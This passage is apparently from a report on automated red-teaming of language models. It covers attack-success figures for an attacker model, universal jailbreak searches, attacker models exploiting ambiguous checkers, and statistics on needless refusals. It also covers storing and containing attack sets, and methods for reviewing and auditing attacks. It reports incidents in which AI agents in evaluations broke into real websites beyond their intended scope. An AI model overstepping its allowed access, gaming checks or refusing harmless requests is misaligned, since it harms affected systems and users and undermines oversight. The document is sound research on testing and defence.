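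| Model | GPT‑Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | Competition attacks, chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. The gaps in the first column are also small. Still, a team choosing the safest version from GPT‑Red's results would have picked the one most vulnerable to the competition's attacks.

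Anthropic's test is the best available check by an outsider, and it showed almost no gain from the latest step of training with GPT‑Red. Earlier steps may still have helped, because OpenAI had also used earlier versions of the attacker on GPT‑5.5, and the test didn't measure their effect. Anthropic is also a competitor, and it used a fixed set of attacks, a method that it warns in its own system card can give false reassurance.

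In Anthropic's tests of its own models, attack success varied widely with the setting and the attacker. Without additional safeguards, fewer than 1% of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in coding and computer-use tests. In a browser test that used injections from professional red teamers, 29.7% of attempts succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks worked.

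GPT‑Red had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations, so there is less reason to expect it to protect against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT‑5.5. It also describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero.

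The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that monitored for harmful content. Even so, fixing the best attack from a very large automated search had not stopped outside testers from finding others.

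There is also some evidence that training a model against one attacker protects it against others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained small models to refuse one attacker's varied prompts. The models then resisted several other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, without getting worse at other tasks. All of the attackers were built to provoke toxic text, so the transfer was fairly easy.

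OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the multi-turn attackers were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI had changed several parts of its safety training by then, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to GPT‑Red's approach.

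### When the target learns from invalid attacks

Training on a judge's mistakes can change how the target behaves. In a loop like Tava's, each attack the judge marks as successful becomes an example that trains the target to refuse. This does little damage if the request was harmful and the judge was wrong only about the answer. But if the request was harmless, such as a question about adult dating apps, the target learns to refuse ordinary users.

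OpenAI gives an example of an attacker model exploiting a checker in this way. The target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic checker would have marked any such reply as a violation. A person would probably have recognized this at once as a flaw in the test. A target trained on many attacks like this one might start refusing to answer in other languages.

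OpenAI describes such ambiguous cases as a common trick of its attacker models. It used a set of them as one of its benchmarks for GPT‑5.6, so some of the measured improvement may come from the model getting better at satisfying the checker. In a later version of these tests, OpenAI revised the grading to remove ambiguity.

The design of the training also limits the damage. The defender has to finish its original task, so refusing everything would be a poor strategy. When GPT‑Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the target needs to help the user. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's pipeline rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. An automatic filter therefore judges plausibility in place of human reviewers, and it could have blind spots of its own.

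OpenAI says it tested GPT‑5.6 for needless refusals, but its announcement of GPT‑Red gives no figures. The system card gives these figures for biology, where OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

| Model | Harmless requests handled without a needless refusal | Safe responses to the most dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.2 | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 69.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
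| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 94.3% |

Of the four models, GPT‑5.4 responded most safely to dangerous requests, but it needlessly refused about 30% of harmless ones. For GPT‑5.6, OpenAI added training data on both sides of the line between acceptable and forbidden requests. Needless refusals almost disappeared, while safety declined slightly. These figures do not isolate the effect of machine-written attacks, but they show how common needless refusals can become and that better data can eliminate most of them.

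### Storing the attacks and containing the attacker

A pipeline that runs without review can accumulate working attacks much faster than people could write or read them. These attacks can still do harm after the newest model is fixed. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT‑Red's training against other GPT versions, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT‑5 models. Many of the prompts that Lee and colleagues generated also worked on models that weren't used to train the attacker. Someone who stole such attacks could therefore use them on older models still in service, and perhaps on other companies' products.

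Human review also creates a security risk, because every reviewer is another person with access to the attacks. A company that replaces 50 contractors with an automatic filter ends up with a larger collection of attacks but fewer people who could leak it. Whether this reduces the overall risk depends on how well the company secures its computers and how much it trusts its reviewers.

The attacker model is harder to reproduce than its attacks, and leaking it would be more dangerous because it can write new attacks after developers block the old ones. OpenAI uses GPT‑Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases. OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is not trivial. This difficulty offers some protection, but OpenAI has described the method publicly, and several academic teams have built weaker attackers from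 models that anyone can download.

To contain GPT‑6 Astra, which has strong hacking abilities, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts access to them and monitors all internal use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a job. A model trained specifically to attack other systems arguably needs at least as much protection.

### The people who read the attacks

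Human review can harm the reviewers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects of red teaming, so it draws on studies of content moderators, emergency workers and others who regularly face distressing material. Long exposure may contribute to lasting psychological symptoms, changes in beliefs, physical illness and substance abuse. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support the organizers choose to provide.

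*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that employers should treat harm to red teamers as a workplace safety issue. It compares red teamers not only with content moderators but also with actors, therapists and conflict photographers, because red teamers have to take on a hostile role in conversation. People who review machine-written attacks avoid much of that role-playing. Their work is closer to content moderation, and they are less personally involved but have much more to read. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of work is more harmful.

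Removing human review before a run spares people from reading the attack prompts, but someone may still have to check the model's answers. A dangerous or cruel answer can be more disturbing than the prompt. Suppose a team stops approving 12,000 attacks a week and instead rechecks 600 apparent successes. Its reviewers read 95% fewer items, but a much larger share of those items is likely to be harmful. The total strain on reviewers could still fall a lot, especially if the team rotates the work and provides support.

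### Approving an attack and authorizing a test

Some automated tests have affected systems they were not meant to affect. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

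*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two further incidents at outside testing organizations. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents had internet access to download tools, and some also used real outside accounts and services. The institute had named several systems as off limits but had not explained how the agents could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed to the incident. At the security company Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site.

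These incidents suggest that authorizing an attack's use is a separate decision from reviewing its content. A content reviewer decides whether the attack is a valid and useful test, while the person who authorizes its use decides which systems it may reach, whose accounts and data it may put at risk, and when the test must stop. A developer can stop requiring approval of an attack's content and still require authorization for its use.

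In OpenAI's vending machine test, canceling another customer's order harms nobody in the simulation where GPT‑Red practiced, but the same message sent to the live system could affect a real customer. Whether the test is acceptable depends on who owns the system, whose order it is and whether anyone can restore it, so reading the message more carefully would not settle the question.

Authorizing a test also takes far less time than reading every attack, because one authorization can cover any number of attacks within the same limits. After the two outside incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test.

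The approval is only useful if something enforces it. The institute's evaluation began on July 25, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff then contained the activity within about an hour. If an attacker model keeps adapting during a live test, nobody can approve its messages in advance, so the limits have to apply to what it can do. For example, testers can block all but a few network addresses, give the model test accounts with little money, and have it shut down automatically if it tries to exceed these limits.

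## How can people review attacks without discarding the unusual ones?

Isolating a test from real systems also makes it safer to run attacks that nobody has approved. Reviewers can then judge an attack by what it did instead of guessing from its wording. They still decide which results to believe and which attacks to keep, so whether unusual attacks are kept also depends on what the team asks reviewers, which attacks they see and what happens to the ones they reject. Researchers have tried parts of most of the designs below, but often on material other than machine-written attacks, and none measured how many unusual attacks a design saves.

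### Run the attacks before people review them

To let reviewers see results first, a team can work in this order:

1. Build a copy of the target system in which simulated services replace the real ones.
2. Return the copy to the same starting state before each attack.
3. Run every attack, apart from exact duplicates.
4. Check the system's records for evidence that it broke a stated rule.
5. Show reviewers the evidence for every apparent success and for a random sample of the other attacks.

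Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built environments of this kind for ten existing AI agent applications, with 46 attack scenarios. The trading agent places orders with a simulated broker, and the email agent uses an imitation of Gmail. To decide whether an attack succeeded, a separate program looks for evidence such as a customer's data in an outgoing email, and ignores the attacking tool's own report.

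The pipeline also records failed runs, such as those that time out, separately from attacks that the agent resisted. Otherwise, a team might conclude that an unusual attack doesn't work when it never reached the target.

In one of two trial runs, the agent refused the attacker's opening request but gave away confidential information by the fifth message, after the attacker falsely claimed authority. A reviewer who had seen only the opening message might well have rejected the attack. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare attacking tools, however. It shows that this order of work is practical, but it doesn't measure how many attacks are saved from rejection.

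*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement called shadow mode, in which an agent works on real inputs but cannot change anything outside the test. Shadow mode needs no simulated services, but a multi-step attack may stop early if a later step depends on a blocked action.

### Ask about validity and plausibility separately

Reviewers can rate validity and plausibility separately, and reject an attack only if it is invalid. The team can use the plausibility ratings to decide which attacks to run first, or to report how realistic the set is. If realism is part of what the test measures, the team should include it in the definition of validity before review starts.

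This keeps reviewers from treating an attack as defective just because it looks odd. It also keeps the odd attacks available as sources of ideas, which is how practitioners in the PersonaTeaming study used unrealistic suggestions.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of what a plausibility filter discards. It used language models to rewrite users' messages to draw out unhealthy social behavior from chatbots, such as flattery. One check tested whether the response broke a rule. In another, a model ranked each rewrite alongside three example messages by how likely a person was to have written them, and the rewrite was rejected if it came last. Even if the model couldn't tell the four messages apart, this rule would reject a quarter of the rewrites, because one of the four must rank last.

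Seven people then saw pairs of messages and tried to pick the real one. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the plausibility filter and 36% of the time when it had failed. Guessing would give 50%, so people usually mistook even the rejected rewrites for the real messages. This shows that a plausibility check can discard text that people find natural, although the filter here was a model and the messages were not attacks.

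*IPV-Bench* (2026), which tests ways to protect images from misuse in AI-generated video, sent prompts that failed its automatic checks to human reviewers instead of deleting them. Its developers also left out a check that would have penalized adversarial prompts for describing actions more than objects. But reviewers could replace a flagged prompt with its highest-scoring alternative, so the automatic scores could still determine which prompts were kept.

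### Review some attacks from every group

If reviewers can't check every attack, the team can group similar attacks, set a quota for each group, and review every attack in any group smaller than its quota. A random sample of all the attacks would consist mostly of common ones.

Suppose the team in the four-family example has run all 1,000 attacks but has time to check only 100 results. The table compares a random sample with roughly equal quotas.

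| Family | Attacks run | Random sample | Successes expected | Equal quotas | Successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 700 | 70 | 1.4 | 27 | 0.5 |
| False authority | 200 | 20 | 0.6 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Mixing languages | 80 | 8 | 1.2 | 26 | 3.9 |
| Claiming the task is already done | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 9.2 |

Quotas find more successes here because the rare families succeed more often. If the common families succeeded more often, quotas would find fewer successes, but reviewers would still examine enough attacks from every family. To estimate the overall success rate, the team has to weight each family's success rate by its share of the 1,000 attacks.

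The grouping method can hide the attacks that quotas are meant to protect. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) grouped successful attacks by topic and by tactic, and in one setting found 14 topics and nine families of tactics. Its clustering program needed at least 15 similar items to form a group. The families in the four-family example have 14, 6, 12 and 4 successes, so none would form a group. A team can reduce this problem by grouping all the attacks before checking which succeeded, and by giving the ungrouped attacks their own quota.

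*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method to check its results. Experts examine a stratified sample, drawn from each of several groups, to estimate how many reported vulnerabilities are false. To estimate how many successful attacks were missed, they would also have to sample the apparent failures.

### Keep the disagreements between reviewers

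Requiring unanimous approval favors attacks that seem reasonable to everyone. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, developed an alternative while studying 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a Google DeepMind model break its rules:

1. Two annotators rate on a four-point scale whether the model broke a particular rule, and explain their ratings.
2. If the ratings are at least two steps apart, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations.
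3. The third person adds a rating and an explanation, and the researchers keep all three.

The explanations revealed problems with the rules, as well as differences of opinion, that a majority vote would have hidden. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke a rule, and about whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it.

The researchers also varied the annotators' backgrounds. When a conversation involved hate speech, members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper gives two conflicting figures for other annotators across both rules, 30% and 39%, so the separate figures for each rule are safer to use. Weidinger and colleagues argue that group members'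 judgment has more authority on harms directed at them, though the higher rate doesn't prove that they were right.

People's backgrounds made no significant difference to how well they attacked the model. Because people wrote these attacks, the study doesn't show whether reviewers with varied backgrounds would keep more unusual machine-written ones.

Before a run, a team could reject an attack only if every reviewer considers it invalid. If three reviewers each accept a valid attack 90% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time, independently of one another, this rule would keep 99.9% of the valid attacks, compared with 73% if approval had to be unanimous. It would also let through 49% of the invalid attacks instead of 1%. The rule is a good choice if running an attack takes few resources and someone checks the successes, but not if the attacks go straight into training.

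### Run a sample of the rejected attacks

None of these designs shows what reviewers still get wrong, so the team can run a random sample of the rejected attacks, mixed with accepted ones, and have someone check the results without knowing which attacks were rejected.

In the four-family example, reviewers rejected 561 attacks, of which about 25 would have worked. A random sample of 100 of these should therefore contain four or five successes, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. Reading the 100 results would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

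Finding four successes would put the rejected attacks' success rate between about 1% and 10%, with 95% confidence, so reviewers would have missed between about 6 and 56 successes. That range is wide, but far narrower than the 0 to 561 possible without an audit.

If none of the 100 works, the team still can't conclude that reviewers missed nothing. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which a sample of 100 would contain no successes 5% of the time:

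(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

A rate of 3% would mean about 17 missed successes among the 561, more than the 11 that reviewers kept. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attacks with no successes.

A random sample is also weak evidence about rare families. Only about three of the 100 sampled attacks would use the claim that the task is already done, and there is roughly an even chance that none of those would succeed. The team would do better to run all 91 rejected attacks from the two rare families, which should reveal about 15 successes, and sample the rest. The team wouldn't know beforehand that these families were the most productive, but small groups take little effort to test in full.

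Lawyers use a similar check, called elusion testing, when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, in which an order required one party to read a random sample of the documents it had left out. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends sampling the accepted ones too. Sampling only the discarded attacks can mislead in the same way. Reviewers in the example appear to have kept 30% of all successes, but if half of the successes they kept were false, the true figure would be 18%.

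An audit can also support formal guarantees. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) studies how to decide when a developer has tested enough. In one version of its method, a cheap automatic labeler reads every result and a trusted labeler checks a random share. The guarantee holds only if every real failure has at least some minimum chance of being checked by the trusted labeler. A pipeline in which a reviewer's rejection is final breaks this condition.

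They tested the method on records of AI coding sessions, with a language model standing in for the trusted labeler. Reaching their target took an average of 896 trusted labels, compared with 3,045 when the trusted labeler checked everything. But it took 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, so the method suits a team with plenty of computing power and few reviewers. A second version didn't reduce the number of trusted labels, since it needed 3,297.

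### Estimate what nobody has seen yet

An audit covers only attacks that the attacker model has already written. To estimate what more testing might find, researchers have borrowed a method for predicting events that have never happened. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species.

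The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals something new is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine that any one of the n results had come last. It would have been new only if nothing else of its kind had appeared. If 1,000 attacks reveal five kinds of failure that appear only once, the chance that the next attack reveals another kind is about 0.5%.

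The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. In the four-family example, every family has several successes, so the estimate is zero. If the team counted each of the 36 successful prompts as a separate kind, the estimate would be 3.6%. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a more useful rule for developers, which is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. They also point out that the estimate does not account for severity, so a very rare but disastrous failure hardly affects it.

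*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) showed that the method can greatly overestimate the chance of a discovery when new things arrive in bunches. In one example, a single input reaches more than 1,000 new parts of a program, and the estimated probability jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's corrected method counts the tests that contain something seen only once, rather than counting each such thing, and gives 0.03. The same correction would help with long conversations that expose several failures at once.

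A more serious problem is that Good–Turing assumes each test is an independent draw from an unchanging source, whereas an adaptive attacker changes as it learns. Böhme's early results were encouraging even for an adaptive fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining risk, because an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs. The paper proposed new estimators to correct for this. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out an experiment to test whether estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach become reliable late in a campaign.

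Mode collapse can also lead a red team to underestimate how many weaknesses remain. If an attacker model presents every request as a thriller plot, it will stop finding new kinds of failure, and the estimate of what remains to be found will approach zero. Adding a diversity reward might then lead the attacker straight to another weakness. The earlier estimate reflected what that attacker was likely to find, not how many weaknesses the target had. It also excluded any kind of attack that reviewers always removed before the run.

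Li, Hays and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily between tests, because past results then can't be used to predict future ones. Their method assumes that this chance never rises. Its estimate remains valid however often a team checks it, while the standard method's estimate is valid only at a moment chosen beforehand. A red team could meet the condition by freezing a copy of its attacker model and drawing a batch of independent attacks from it. The estimate would apply only to that copy, so the team would need a new one after more training.

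### A tool that lets experts take over

Some of these ideas appear in ARES, a tool that the British company Faculty developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. This report's only source on the tool's trial is the developer's own account, *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026).

An expert gives ARES a topic. One model writes opening questions, another plays the attacker in conversations with the target, and a third scores each conversation for qualities such as accuracy and the target's willingness to help. Questions from high-scoring conversations guide the next batch. The expert can filter conversations by score, mark or hide them, and take over at any point. An expert who notices something odd can therefore pursue it instead of just accepting or rejecting the whole attack. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes a similar division of labor, in which machines do some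 tasks, people do others with a machine's help, and people do the rest alone.

Seven biology experts attacked two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, once with ARES and once through an ordinary chat interface, in an order that varied between experts. With ARES, they generated hundreds of conversations across their sessions. With the chat interface, they had a median of five conversations per session, though some ran to 50 messages.

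Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but only the willingness score rose significantly on both models. Clarke cautions that differences in the setup might explain some of the increase. Experts had mixed trust in the automatic scores and preferred to work by hand when an attack required creativity or fine judgment.

The trial did not measure how varied the attacks were, and Clarke lists a measure of coverage as unfinished work. Experts who use the score filter to open only the highest-scoring conversations could still miss unusual successes. Adding a few random low-scoring conversations to each expert's list would provide a check.

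### What a report should disclose

Readers of a red-teaming report usually can't tell how much review changed the attacks. Ahmad and colleagues list details that developers might publish, including which versions of a model they tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but the list doesn't include rejected attacks. Even if a report disclosed the attacker model's instructions, readers still wouldn't know what reviewers had rejected.

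The table shows what a report could include, using the four-family example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacks proposed, reviewed and rejected | 1,000, 1,000 and 561 |
| Rejections by family | 350 role play, 120 false authority, 72 mixing languages, 19 claiming the task is already done |
| Reasons for rejection | Separate counts for invalid, implausible, duplicate and too dangerous to run |
| Effective number of families before and after review | 2.34 and 1.78 |
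| Audit of rejected attacks | 100 run, with the number of real successes |

Such counts take little space to report. For example, Huang and colleagues report that automatic filters reduced 3.2 million user messages to 1,047 candidates, of which 368 remained after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and 322 after a manual check.

Diversity measures such as self-BLEU can change with the size of the set, so a fair test would compare the attacks that reviewers kept with a random sample of the same number of proposals. The report should also give the range of techniques that succeeded, as Damianakis and Psounis recommend. Of three defenses they compared, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

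A report can state what share of each attack family reviewers approved, and whether anyone ran the rest, without printing any attacks. If reviewers approved only 5% of a family and nobody ran the rest, readers would know to treat a low success rate for that family as a gap in the testing.
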